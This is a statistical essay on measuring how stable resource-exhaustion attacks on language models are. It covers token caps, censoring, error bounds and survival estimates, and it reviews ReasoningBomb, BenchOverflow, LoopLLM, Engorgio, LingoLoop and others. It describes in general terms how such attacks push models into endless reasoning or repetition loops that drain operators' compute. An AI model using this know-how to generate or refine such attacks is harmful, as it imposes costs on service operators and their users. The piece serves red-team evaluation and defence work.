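Guan and colleagues studied overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning after it could have answered. They gave 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming to six open models and sampled 16 reasoning traces per question from each. They cut every trace at many points, generated 16 answers from each cut and found the earliest point where accuracy peaked. On average, 64.3% of a trace's tokens came after that point. For two traces by the same model on the same question, this share differed by an average of 20.23 percentage points.

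The average over all questions and models was much steadier. When the team kept only two randomly chosen traces per question, the average stayed between 63.88% and 64.82% in 95% of draws. The bootstrap over questions and traces gave a wider interval, 63.10% to 65.60%, even with all 16 traces. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of questions, so two traces per question were enough for the overall average, though not for an individual question.

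Using four answers per cut instead of 16 raised the expected share from 64.3% to 74.7%, because the method picks the earliest maximum and ties for the maximum are more common in small samples. Like the range, a statistic based on a maximum can shift systematically with sample size.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* estimates how many runs a single item needs, using 160 short puzzles that asked for the better of two explanations. The estimates are based on the standard deviation of the logarithm of each puzzle's token count and imply a target standard error of about 0.1, or roughly 10% uncertainty in an item's typical length.

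| Model | Temperature | Standard deviation of log length | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.28 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0 | 0.42 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.0 | 0.76 | more than 59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.0 | 1.63 | more than 268 |

Dividing these standard deviations by √3 gives the standard error for three runs, which is about 12% for DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0.6, 27% for GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 1.0, and a factor of about 2.6 for GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 2.0. DeepSeek-R1's spread barely changed with temperature, so a tester can't choose the number of runs from the temperature alone.

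The study also checked how many runs it took for the correlation between reasoning length and human response times to settle. At the recommended temperatures, it took 8 runs for DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B. At temperature 2.0, it took 6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 24 for Qwen3-32B, and the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B did not settle within 25. This check is weaker because it drew subsets from a pool of only 10 or 25 runs, and subsets that contain nearly the whole pool must give similar correlations. The figure of 24 runs out of 25 is therefore poor evidence that Qwen3-32B's correlation had settled.

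The puzzles were short and harmless, so these counts may not carry over to attack prompts, but the method does. A tester can run a few randomly chosen attack prompts 20 or 30 times each, estimate the standard deviation of the replies' log lengths, and divide it by the standard error they want. The square of the result is the number of runs each item needs, provided few replies reached the token cap.

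## Why do outputs near the token cap look so stable?

The steadiest results in the ReasoningBomb tests came from Nemotron-3 Nano, whose replies nearly filled the cap of 32,768 tokens. Its replies to the 128-token version of the attack averaged 32,530 ± 351 tokens, with a relative error bound of 1.1%, and its replies to the 512-token version averaged 32,230 ± 517 tokens, with a bound of 1.6%. Its replies to the 256-token version were further from the cap, averaging 28,537 ± 4,189 tokens, with a bound of 14.7%.

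Liu and colleagues suggest that successful prompts reliably steer the model into prolonged reasoning, which random sampling can do little to shorten. They may be right, but the cap cuts off every long reply at the same point, so the measured lengths would vary just as little even if the replies' natural lengths varied enormously.

### What the cap hides

Statisticians call this censoring. If x is the length that a run would have reached without a cap, and C is the cap, the recorded length is

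y = min(x, C)

Suppose three runs of one prompt would end after 40,000, 60,000 and 90,000 tokens without a cap. How much their recorded lengths vary depends on where the tester sets the cap.

| Token cap | Recorded lengths | Mean | Half-range | Half-range ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000, 60,000, 90,000 | 63,333 | 25,000 | 39% |
| 64,000 | 40,000, 60,000, 64,000 | 54,667 | 12,000 | 22% |
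| 50,000 | 40,000, 50,000, 50,000 | 46,667 | 5,000 | 11% |
| 32,000 | 32,000, 32,000, 32,000 | 32,000 | 0 | 0% |

Every row uses the same model, prompt and random draws. The three 32,000-token replies to item C in the earlier worked example could have come from runs like these. The mean also falls, so the average length of a heavily capped attack is a lower limit on its natural length.

A prompt does not have to reach the cap every time to look perfectly stable. If each run reaches it with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs reach it is

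P(half-range is zero because of the cap) = pⁿ

| Chance that a run reaches the cap | All 3 runs | All 4 runs | All 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

With three runs, a prompt that stops short of the cap one time in ten will show no variation 73% of the time. The number of prompts that look this stable depends on more than the test's cap-hit share, which is the fraction of all its runs that reach the cap. If the share is 90% because every prompt reaches the cap nine times in ten, about 73% of the prompts will have a half-range of zero. That figure rises to 90% if nine prompts in ten always reach the cap and the rest never do.

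### A ceiling on the error bound

Even when some runs fall short, a mean close to the cap leaves little room for variation. Suppose the n runs of a prompt average (1 − e) × C, so that e is the fraction by which the mean falls short. Together, the runs are then n × e × C tokens short of the cap. The range is widest when a single run accounts for the whole shortfall and the others are exactly at the cap. The half-range therefore cannot exceed n × e × C / 2, and dividing by the mean gives

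half-range ÷ mean ≤ n × e / (2 × (1 − e))

For three runs, the relative half-range is at most 1.5% if they average 99% of the cap, 7.9% if they average 95%, and 16.7% if they average 90%. The limit rises with the number of runs, reaching 26.3% for ten runs averaging 95% of the cap. (If n × e is greater than 1, a tighter limit applies, because no run can fall short by more than the whole cap.) This result holds however the lengths are distributed. It also holds for the relative error bound of a whole set of prompts, since averaging both sides over the prompts preserves the inequality.

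If the replies in a three-run test average more than about 89% of the cap, the test's relative error bound will be lower than the 17.9% for AIME 2024, whatever the prompts are.

On Nemotron, the 128-token version of ReasoningBomb averaged 238 tokens below the cap, so its error bound could not have exceeded 357 tokens. The reported bound is 351, so almost all of the missing tokens must have come from prompts where one run ended early and the other two reached the cap or came very close. If the prompts behaved alike, the runs were independent and the short replies had similar lengths, the expected error bound from three runs would equal this 357-token maximum multiplied by the cap-hit share, which puts the share at roughly 98%. About eight of the 450 runs would then have ended early, typically some 14,000 tokens below the cap. A relative error bound of 1.1% is therefore compatible with an occasional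 reply that is little more than half as long as the others.

For the 512-token version, the reported ± 517 is only 64% of the ceiling of 807. This could happen if a few prompts gave short replies in all three runs, which would lower the mean without widening the ranges much.

The cap can also reveal inconsistencies in a table. On MiniMax-M2, the 256-token version averaged 30,924 ± 7,252 tokens, but under a cap of 32,768 the error bound could not have exceeded 2,766. The comparison attack ICL averaged 31,498 ± 5,828 tokens on the same model, although its error bound could not have exceeded 1,905. Either some MiniMax runs had a higher cap than the one Liu and colleagues state for open models, or these entries contain errors.

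Nemotron also strongly influences the averages over all ten models. The table below shows the relative error bounds for completion tokens, recalculated without Nemotron.

| Prompt set | All ten models | Without Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb, 128 | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| ReasoningBomb, 256 | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512 | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| LLM-Gen | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 17.9% | 19.7% |

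Without Nemotron, ReasoningBomb's advantage over LLM-Gen falls from 21% to 9% for the 128-token version and from 15% to 4% for the 512-token version. The 256-token version, which did not come as close to the cap on Nemotron, goes from the least stable of the three to the most stable. ReasoningBomb still leads, but most of the lead for the 128-token and 512-token versions came from Nemotron, whose replies the cap had cut off.

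### Does BenchOverflow show reliable overflow?

A lower cap makes censoring more likely, and BenchOverflow (Feiglin et al.) capped replies at only 5,000 tokens. It tested nine models with nine strategies for provoking long replies, running 100 prompts per strategy four times each, for a total of 3,600 attack replies per model. It reports cap-saturation rates, the shares of replies that exceed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Since no reply could be longer than 5,000 tokens, the last rate is in practice the share of replies that hit the cap. Two of the nine strategies dominated at that threshold, while ordinary chat prompts rarely reached it.

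The standard deviation across a prompt's four runs was mostly close to zero on five of the models but often exceeded 1,000 tokens on the other four. Feiglin and colleagues take the low values to mean that once a prompt triggers overflow (their term for excessive output), it generally does so reliably.

If four runs have nearly equal lengths, they may all have reached the cap, they may all be short refusals, or the model may naturally write replies of almost the same length. The last explanation is unlikely for replies of several thousand tokens. The typical deviations that Wang, Qian and colleagues measured would be roughly 350 to 550 tokens for a 3,000-token reply. They studied other models and tasks, but natural variation would have to be much smaller here to produce four nearly equal lengths.

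Short refusals probably account for some of the low standard deviations. Gemma-2-9B, one of the five stable models, refused in 92.8% of its replies to one strategy. Feiglin and colleagues note that refusals to this strategy were often under 1,000 tokens. A prompt that gets four brief refusals has a low standard deviation because the attack consistently fails.

Censoring is the most plausible explanation for the similar lengths of the long replies, but it doesn't refute all of the paper's conclusion. If overflow means reaching 5,000 tokens, four capped runs are four overflows. They are still weak evidence of reliability, because a prompt that reaches the cap only 84% of the time has an even chance of doing so in all four runs. If overflow instead means the cost to an operator with a higher cap, the data don't show how much that cost would vary.

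The same explanation fits the unstable models. Three runs at the 5,000-token cap and one at 1,000 have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, so when a prompt reaches the cap in only some runs, its standard deviation easily exceeds 1,000. Feiglin and colleagues report that the same prompt can get both short and extremely long replies, especially from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Llama models. Plotting each prompt's standard deviation against the number of its runs that reached the cap would show how much of the apparent stability comes from censoring.

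Censoring can also hide the effect of a defence. The reminder to be concise worked less well against one of the two strategies that most often reached the cap. If the reminder had cut replies from a natural length of 20,000 tokens to 6,000, the test would have recorded 5,000 both times and shown no effect.

### Counting the runs that never stop

A tester can avoid some of these ambiguities by counting how many runs of each prompt reach the cap. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt in their main experiment ten times at temperature 1. Their cap was four times the model's context window, the amount of text a model can nominally handle at once. For each prompt, they plot the longest of the ten replies and the stall rate, the share of runs that reach the cap without producing an end-of-sequence token.

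A few prompts accounted for much of the stalling, which the overall average could not have revealed. On Phi-3-mini, a small open model, 6.8% of replies to the 871 prompts were at least four context windows long and so reached the cap. If every prompt had the same 6.8% chance of stalling, about half of them would have stalled at least once in ten runs, but only about three would have stalled four times or more. The actual distribution had a heavier tail than that.

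The longest of ten replies shows how bad the outcome can get, but it is a less useful guide to stability than the stall rate, which measures how often the worst outcome occurs. A prompt that stalls once has the same maximum length as one that stalls every time.

The paper's second experiment has high stall rates but cannot show whether they are repeatable, because Manu and colleagues sent each prompt only once. They did 1,000 runs per model and generated a prompt separately for each run. On Phi-3-mini, 46.0% of runs stalled, and the average length was 11,061 tokens under a cap of 16,384, with a standard deviation of 5,855 across runs. On LLaMA-2-7B, 28.7% stalled. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their stall rates may not apply to current systems.

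### Replies that get stuck in a loop

Some prompts may reach the cap almost every time because the model starts to repeat itself, not because of how the outputs are measured. Each repetition becomes part of the model's input and can make the next one more likely. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token. As repetitions accumulated, the entropy fell quickly to a low level. The probabilities of the repeated tokens rose almost without interruption until they leveled off near a maximum, which left very little probability for any other token, including the one that ends the reply.

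A loop can reliably reach the cap even if it has a small chance of ending at each token. If that chance is one in a million, about 97% of loops will last for 32,768 tokens, but if it is one in 10,000, only about 4% will. A prompt that drives the model into the first kind of loop on every run has a stable effect, and the low error bound correctly reflects that reaching the cap is repeatable. The lengths these outputs would reach without the cap remain unknown and could still vary a great deal.

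Li and colleagues tested two versions of their attack, one producing loops of a single token and the other producing loops of a short phrase. Their results for two models under different caps allow a partial test of the loop explanation.

| Model | Kind of loop | Token cap | Average length | Average ÷ cap | Prompts counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Single token | 1,024 | 981 | 96% | 93% |
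| Llama3-8B | Single token | 4,096 | 3,892 | 95% | 94% |
| Llama3-8B | Phrase | 1,024 | 887 | 87% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | Phrase | 4,096 | 3,398 | 83% | 81% |
| Llama2-7B | Single token | 1,024 | 988 | 96% | 92% |
| Llama2-7B | Single token | 2,048 | 1,930 | 94% | 92% |

The average output length almost kept pace with the cap, even when the cap on Llama3-8B was four times as high. If the lower cap had only cut off replies that were about to end, the average would have fallen well behind. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues revised each prompt until its output reached the cap or they ran out of attempts, so the prompts in the two tests may differ.

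The team ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if at least three runs (more than 12.5%) reached the cap. The success rates in the table are therefore the share of prompts that met this threshold, not the share of runs that reached the cap. The average lengths are stronger evidence of repeatability. If they include all 16 runs, an average of 95% of the cap means that at most 10% of runs ended before reaching half the cap.

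A simple defence gives further evidence that these outputs were loops. When the team stopped generation after too many consecutive copies of one token, the success rate of the single-token version on Llama3-8B fell from 93% to 14%, and its average length fell from 981 tokens to 439. The phrase version's success rate fell only from 79% to 76%, so a check for loops has to look for repeated phrases too. Success was also lower at temperature 1.2 than at 0.6, so a loop can recur reliably at one temperature and less reliably at another.

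It is unclear whether Nemotron's near-cap replies to ReasoningBomb were loops. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check replies from another model, Qwen3-32B, for signs of an attack, including repetitive loops. GPT-4o flagged only 1.3% of the replies to the 512-token version of ReasoningBomb. But it was given only the first 2,000 tokens of each reply, so it would have missed any loop that began later. Qwen3-32B's replies also averaged 19,698 tokens, well below the cap.

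### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test is to raise the cap and rerun the same prompts. The two invented attacks below both have a cap-hit share of 90% at 32,000 tokens, and all the prompts within each attack behave alike.

| Token cap | Looping replies: cap-hit share | All three runs capped | Long but finite replies: cap-hit share | All three runs capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 90% | 73% | 90% | 73% |
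| 64,000 | 89% | 70% | 45% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 88% | 68% | 5% | 0.01% |

The attacks are indistinguishable at the lowest cap. At the higher caps, the looping attack still looks stable, but the other attack's natural variation becomes visible.

Testers with open models can feed a capped reply back in and let the model continue from where it stopped, instead of starting over. If they keep the settings the same, the completed replies have the same distribution as replies from uninterrupted runs. They can also apply lower caps to the lengths they have already recorded by replacing every longer length with the new cap. If the relative error bound is still rising as the lower cap approaches the real one, a higher real cap would probably raise the bound further.

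Context windows and budgets limit how far a tester can raise the cap. When the cap has to stay low, readers can use the share of outputs that hit it to judge how much of the apparent stability could be due to censoring. Some tests also have more than one limit. For Claude and Gemini, Liu and colleagues allowed 64,000 output tokens but set a budget of 32,000 for reasoning, so a reply could have hit the reasoning limit without reaching the overall cap.

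The text of a capped reply can also show whether the model was looping. Manu and colleagues measure this by finding the last eight-token sequence that had not appeared earlier in the reply and counting the tokens after it. If that count is 14,000 in a capped reply of 16,000 tokens, the model produced nothing new for most of the reply. If the count is close to zero, the model was still producing new text when it reached the cap, and the reply might have ended soon afterward.

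### Estimating what lies beyond the cap

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and their methods also work for token counts. A survival curve shows the share of runs still going after t tokens. Loops make the curve level off because runs that enter a loop rarely end. If the curve is still falling steeply at the cap, many of the capped runs would probably have ended soon after. When every run has the same cap, the curve ends at that cap.

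The Kaplan–Meier method can combine runs that have different caps. For example, if ten runs have a cap of 16,000 tokens, two might end early and eight reach the cap. If ten more have a cap of 64,000, one might end before 16,000 tokens, three end between 16,000 and 64,000, and six reach the cap. Of all 20 runs, 17 lasted for 16,000 tokens, or 85%. Only the second group could continue past that point, and six of its nine remaining runs, or 67%, lasted to 64,000. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimated 57% chance that a run lasts for 64,000 tokens. The runs with the low cap improve the estimate of the first share.

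Censored regression can estimate lengths beyond the highest cap, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution. Each run that ends naturally contributes the probability density f of its length, and each capped run contributes the probability S(C) of lasting at least to the cap:

likelihood = (product of f(x) over finished runs) × (product of S(C) over capped runs)

The simplest assumption is that a reply has the same chance of ending at every token. The estimated mean length is then the total tokens across all runs divided by the number of runs that ended naturally. If four of ten runs end after 14,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 29,000 tokens, and the other six reach a cap of 32,000, the estimate is 280,000 / 4 = 70,000 tokens.

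| Treatment of the six capped runs | Estimated mean length |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22,000 |
| Count each as 32,000 tokens | 28,000 |
| Treat them as censored | 70,000 |

The first two figures are certain to be too low for these ten runs. The third depends entirely on the assumed shape, and with only four natural endings, its standard error would be about half the estimate. Loops and the heavy-tailed lengths described earlier both violate the assumption. If every run reaches the cap, there are no natural endings to divide by, and no statistical method can recover the missing lengths without outside information.

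Leaving out capped runs means the remaining lengths are all exact, but it removes the longest replies, which matter most for cost. Liu and colleagues excluded replies that reached a cap of 16,384 tokens when they tested a model that predicts reply length. Among the remaining, shorter replies, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.75 on the data used to train the predictor and 0.56 on held-out data.

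Some summary statistics are unaffected by censoring, even without any modeling. The median doesn't change as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the cap. In the second experiment by Manu and colleagues, 46.0% of the runs on Phi-3-mini stalled, so the cap would not have affected the median, though it did affect the mean of 11,061 tokens.

### When stability at the cap is what matters

An operator that uses the same cap as the test never pays for tokens past that cap. Its output cost depends on the recorded length, min(x, C), so a relative error bound of 1.1% correctly describes how little that cost varied between the tested runs. This holds whether the replies were stuck in loops or would have ended a few tokens later.

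The level of the cap then matters more than the variation below it. In the server simulation by Liu and colleagues, when one request in ten was an attack, the server handled 28.5% fewer ordinary requests per minute with a cap of 4,096 tokens (6.90 instead of 9.65) and 49.8% fewer with a cap of 32,768 (4.28 instead of 8.52). Operators cannot simply choose the lowest cap, because it would also cut off long answers that legitimate users need.

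If a study publishes results for each run, an operator with a lower token cap can shorten the recorded lengths to its own cap and recalculate the error bound. This is impossible for an operator with a higher cap, so the 1.1% variation that Liu and colleagues measured on Nemotron under a cap of 32,768 tokens can't be used to estimate how much output lengths for the same prompts would vary under a cap of 128,000.

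## When is one attack more stable than another?

Suppose one attack draws replies of 20,000 ± 4,000 tokens from a model, and another draws replies of 5,000 ± 1,500 tokens. The first is more stable by relative error bound (20% versus 30%), but the second is more stable by absolute error bound (1,500 tokens versus 4,000). A tester has to decide which comparison suits the purpose of the test.

Dividing the half-range by the mean makes sense when longer replies vary more simply because they are longer. If reply lengths vary by chance from 20% below the mean to 20% above it, the half-range is 1,000 tokens for a mean of 5,000 and 4,000 tokens for a mean of 20,000. The relative error bound is 20% in both cases.

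The ratio is misleading when the variation does not grow with length. If every reply to the second attack began with the same extra 10,000 tokens, the result would be 15,000 ± 1,500 tokens. Its relative error bound would fall from 30% to 10%, although the rest of the reply would be as unpredictable as before.

Neither figure directly describes the total load from many requests. Four replies to the second attack contain as many tokens, on average, as one reply to the first. If the four are independent and their lengths roughly normal, long and short replies partly cancel, and the spread of their total is only twice that of a single reply. The total is then about 20,000 ± 3,000 tokens, a spread of 15%. For the same expected number of tokens, the second attack's load is therefore more predictable than the first's.

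### Changing the units or subtracting a baseline

Dividing every length by the same number, or multiplying it by a fixed price per token, leaves the relative error bound unchanged. For example, with a 200-token prompt, 20,000 ± 4,000 output tokens become 100 ± 20 output tokens per input token, and the bound is still 20%.

This rule can fail when prompts differ in length. Suppose a 100-token prompt and a 400-token prompt produce replies of 10,000 ± 1,000 and 10,000 ± 4,000 tokens. Dividing the average error by the average reply length gives a relative error bound of 25%. Per input token, the results are 100 ± 10 and 25 ± 10 output tokens, and the same calculation gives 16%, because the steadier prompt now has four times the weight of the other.

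Subtraction changes the ratio even for a single prompt. Testers often subtract the length of a benign reply to find how many extra tokens an attack caused. If b is a fixed baseline, the half-range stays the same but the mean shrinks:

relative error bound after subtraction = E / (M − b)

| Baseline subtracted | 20,000 ± 4,000 | 5,000 ± 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 23.5% | 75% |
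| 4,500 | 25.8% | 300% |
| 4,900 | 26.5% | 1,500% |

When the remaining mean is close to zero, the percentage becomes useless. In the last row, an error of 50 tokens in the baseline would move the second attack's figure to 1,000% or 3,000%, depending on its direction. Reporting 100 ± 1,500 extra tokens is clearer.

Adding a constant to every output length makes the relative error smaller. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the 32-token attack prompt in its average lengths. One of its averages, 406 tokens, would be 374 without the prompt, and a relative error bound of 50% would rise to 54%.

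Dong and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows faster than the number of tokens. If it grew as the token count to the power of 1.5, a 20% variation in token count would produce a variation of about 30% in computation.

### What has to match

A fair comparison uses the same victim model, token cap, temperature, number of runs and order of averaging for both attacks.

A weak attack can look strong when its results are compared with a baseline from a different model. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that changes a few bits of a model's stored weights instead of its prompt. An earlier version of the paper has a table for "Llama2-7B" in which LLMEffiChecker, a prompt-based attack, appears to more than quadruple the average output length, from 191 tokens with ordinary prompts to 834. The 191 came from the chat version of Llama 2, while the 834 came from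 Dong and colleagues' tests of the base version, where ordinary prompts already averaged 819.

Changing the cap on reply length can change both how large an attack's lead is and how stable the attack looks. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies altered images that make vision-language models, which take images as well as text, repeat themselves. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, the replies to 100 attack images all reached the cap, so their lengths did not vary. Under a cap of 32,000, replies to the same images averaged about three-quarters of the cap. LingoLoop's average reply length was 3.2 times that of Verbose Images, an older attack, at the lower cap and 5.1 times at the higher one.

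Testers also need to match sampling settings other than temperature, such as top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In tests by Fu and colleagues, raising top-p from 0.2 to 0.9 lengthened the average reply to Verbose Images from 276 tokens to 348, but barely affected the length of replies to unattacked images.

### A paired example

Even under matched conditions, one attack can look more stable than another by chance. A tester needs an uncertainty interval for the difference between the attacks, and can make it much narrower by applying both attacks to the same questions. In this invented example, a tester applies attacks P and Q to six questions, with three runs each. Each cell gives the mean and half-range in tokens, with the percentage in parentheses.

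| Question | Attack P | Attack Q | Q minus P, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 ± 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 ± 700 (14%) | 4 |
| 2 | 12,000 ± 3,000 (25%) | 10,000 ± 2,700 (27%) | 2 |
| 3 | 20,000 ± 3,000 (15%) | 10,000 ± 2,200 (22%) | 7 |
| 4 | 10,000 ± 4,000 (40%) | 10,000 ± 4,300 (43%) | 3 |
| 5 | 15,000 ± 3,000 (20%) | 10,000 ± 2,100 (21%) | 1 |
| 6 | 10,000 ± 3,000 (30%) | 10,000 ± 3,700 (37%) | 7 |

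The item percentages average 23.3% for P and 27.3% for Q, a difference of 4.0 points. The six differences have a standard deviation of 2.53 points, so the standard error of their mean is 2.53 / √6 = 1.03. With six pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side:

4.0 ± 2.57 × 1.03, or 1.3 to 6.7 points

On these questions, P is steadier relative to its length, and the interval excludes zero. If the tester had treated the percentages as two unrelated samples, the interval would have run from about −10 to 18 points. Most of the variation comes from the questions, since question 4 produces unsteady replies under both attacks, and pairing removes that shared variation.

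The result is different when stability is measured in tokens. Q looks slightly steadier, with an average half-range of 2,617 tokens compared with 2,833 for P. But the 95% interval for Q minus P runs from −868 to 435 tokens, which includes zero, so the order is uncertain.

Averaging before dividing gives relative error bounds of 22.1% for P and 28.5% for Q, and a difference of 6.5 points instead of 4.0. To get an interval for this difference, the tester can bootstrap whole questions, keeping both attacks' results for each question together. If each attack has its own unrelated prompts, the tester has to resample the two sets separately, and the interval will usually be wider. Without such an interval, a lead as small as ReasoningBomb's two to four points over its steadiest baseline is hard to interpret.

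### Strength is a separate question

A stable attack can still be weak, so ranking attacks by stability alone can put a nearly harmless one first. If a prompt draws a refusal of 98 to 102 tokens every time, its relative error bound is only 2%, but it costs the operator almost nothing. An attack that averages 20,000 tokens with a bound of 40% is much less predictable but costs the operator far more.

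The average of the item minima combines strength and stability in one number. If the shortest and longest replies are equally far from the mean, the attacks at the start of this section have average minima of 16,000 and 3,500 tokens. The first attack therefore produces more tokens even when every prompt gets its shortest reply.

Dong and colleagues use the cap-hit share to measure stability, but it mainly measures how strong an attack is, because a prompt that never reaches the cap is as consistent as one that always does.

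Dropping failed attacks before averaging confuses the two questions further. In *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first checked their attack, RECITE, under a limit of 500 tokens. Only 16% of one version's samples passed on Llava-13B, yet the reported average length for that version on that model is 1,427 tokens. If the other 84% had stopped within 500 tokens, the average over all samples could not have exceeded 748 under the 2,048-token limit, so the reported average must describe mainly the samples that passed. A fair comparison with another attack would have to include the failures or apply the same filter to both.

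### How temperature affects output-length attacks

The table gives average output lengths at different temperatures under a cap of 1,024 tokens. For Engorgio, the attack by Dong and colleagues, the share of outputs that hit the cap follows in parentheses. The last three rows are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model.

| Attack and model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
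| Engorgio, StableLM | 1,022 (98%) | 831 (62%) | 610 (28%) | 514 (33%) | – |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 944 (90%) | 714 (59%) | 553 (40%) | 406 (24%) | – |
| Engorgio, ChatGLM | 980 (95%) | 934 (88%) | 908 (81%) | 820 (71%) | – |
| LingoLoop | – | – | 1,011 | 1,007 | 1,007 |
| Verbose Images | – | – | 310 | 288 | 437 |
| No attack | – | – | 70 | 63 | 81 |

Under the Engorgio attack, Samantha's average output length fell by more than half when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.7. The results of LingoLoop, a newer attack, hardly changed between 0.5 and 1.0. Dong and colleagues ran their main Engorgio tests of Samantha and two other models at 0.1, where the attack was strongest. Those three models date from 2023, so the figures for them are mostly of historical interest.

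BitHydra also kept most of its effect as temperature rose. The earlier version of the paper reports that at the lowest temperatures, average reply length was close to the cap of 2,048 tokens for two small models, Qwen1.5-1.8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. At temperature 1.0, the averages were 1,979 and 1,872 tokens, and 91% and 89% of replies reached the cap.

Gao and colleagues argue that changing the temperature cannot break RECITE's loops, because the probability of the repeated token keeps rising and the next most likely token falls further behind. Whether a loop survives a higher temperature depends on how large the gap between the two tokens' scores has become. Under softmax at temperature T, a gap of g makes the second token's probability e^(−g/T) times the first's. With a gap of 12 and no other likely tokens, the chance that sampling picks the second token at least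 once in 2,000 steps is about 1% at temperature 1 and 49% at temperature 1.5. With a gap of 24, it is about 0.02% even at 1.5. If sampling does pick the second token, the loop may still continue.

### What an average can hide

These results show whether average length changes with temperature, but mostly do not show whether one prompt gives the same result each time. Dong and colleagues queried the model several times but reported only averages and the share of outputs that hit the length cap.

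The researchers found that reply lengths clustered near the cap or at the short end, so the overall average doesn't show how long the shorter replies were. For Samantha, that length can be estimated. At temperature 0.7, 23.8% of replies reached the 1,024-token cap and the overall average was 406 tokens, so the remaining replies must have averaged about 213. At temperature 0.1, the same calculation gives roughly 225, so the overall average was lower there mainly because fewer replies reached the cap.

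Now suppose that every reply at temperature 0.7 had either 213 or 1,024 tokens. If 23.8% of the prompts always reached the cap and the others never did, every half-range would be zero. If instead each prompt reached the cap with a probability p of 23.8%, three independent runs would include both lengths with probability

3 × p × (1 − p) = 54%

The half-range would be 405 tokens for those prompts and zero for the others, or about 221 on average. The relative error bound could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 54% for the same average length and cap-hit share.

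We can learn more from LingoLoop's averages, but only because they are so close to the cap. At temperature 1.0, its replies averaged 98.3% of the cap. By the inequality in the previous section, the relative error bound of a three-run test with that average would be at most 2.5%.

Small changes in an average are hard to interpret without a measure of spread. Fu and colleagues suggest that output length drops between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 because moderate randomness disrupts the generation pattern. But the drop was only about 4 tokens for LingoLoop and 8 for unattacked images, so chance alone might explain it.

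### Running the unattacked prompt just as often

Sampling can produce an unusually long reply even without an attack. To separate the attack's effect from that of sampling, a tester should run the unattacked prompt as many times as the attacked one, with the same settings.

Fu and colleagues sampled replies to unattacked images at every temperature, so each attack can be compared with the normal reply length at the same temperature. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the average reply to Verbose Images grew by 52%, but the average reply to unattacked images grew by 30%, so the attack's replies rose only from 4.6 to 5.4 times the normal length. LingoLoop's replies were already near the length cap, so their average length did not change, and they fell from 16.1 to 12.4 times the normal length because normal replies grew longer.

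Both sides of a comparison need the same number of runs when a tester reports the longest reply or counts a prompt as a success if any run succeeds. Suppose an attack has no effect, and each run has a 10% chance of producing more than 5,000 tokens with or without it. At least one of ten attacked runs will pass 5,000 tokens 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single unattacked run. With ten runs on each side, both figures would be 65%. Half-ranges also grow with the number of runs, so comparing them requires equal numbers of runs too.

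Screening can also create a false effect. In tests of attacks meant to cause wrong answers, a tester might keep only the questions that the model answered correctly on its first, unattacked run. If the model gets each of these questions right 90% of the time, then even without an attack it will get 10% of them wrong on the next run and 41% wrong at least once in five runs.

A tester can catch most of these accidents by rerunning each apparent success five times. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question wrongly, it will do so in at least three of the five reruns only 0.9% of the time. The tester also needs to run the unattacked question five more times, because the model may usually get it wrong and its first correct answer may have been lucky.

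The same control helps explain an attack's stability. If reply length varies by 20% with the attack and by 40% without it, the attack has made the length more predictable. If it varies by 20% in both cases, the stability may come from the model. ReasoningBomb's lead over ordinary AIME problems does not show whether the attack caused the stability, because those problems were not unattacked versions of the same prompts.

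## How do the bounds work when an attack either succeeds or fails?

Coding success as 1 and failure as 0 lets a tester treat verdicts like token counts. An item's maximum over k runs is then 1 if the attack worked at least once, and its minimum is 1 only if it worked every time. The average of the maxima is the any-run success rate, the share of items with at least one success. The average of the minima is the every-run success rate, the share with successes in all k runs. Each run's ASR lies between these two rates, for the same reason that its average reply length lies inside the envelope.

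If an item has the same probability p of success on every run, and the runs are independent, then

P(every run succeeds) = pᵏ

P(at least one run succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For an attack with a 0.3 probability of success on each of ten independent runs, the lower bound is 0.0006%, the chance that every run succeeds, and the upper bound is 97%, the chance that at least one does. Reporting only the upper bound would make an attack that fails 70% of the time look almost certain to work.

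For a set of items, the gap between the every-run and any-run rates depends on how the successes are distributed across the items. The three invented attacks below each have 100 items and a single-run ASR of 30%. The fixed attack always works on 30 items and never on the other 70. The even attack works 30% of the time on every item. The mixed attack always works on 20 items, works half the time on another 20 and never works on the remaining 60. Each cell gives the expected every-run and any-run rates.

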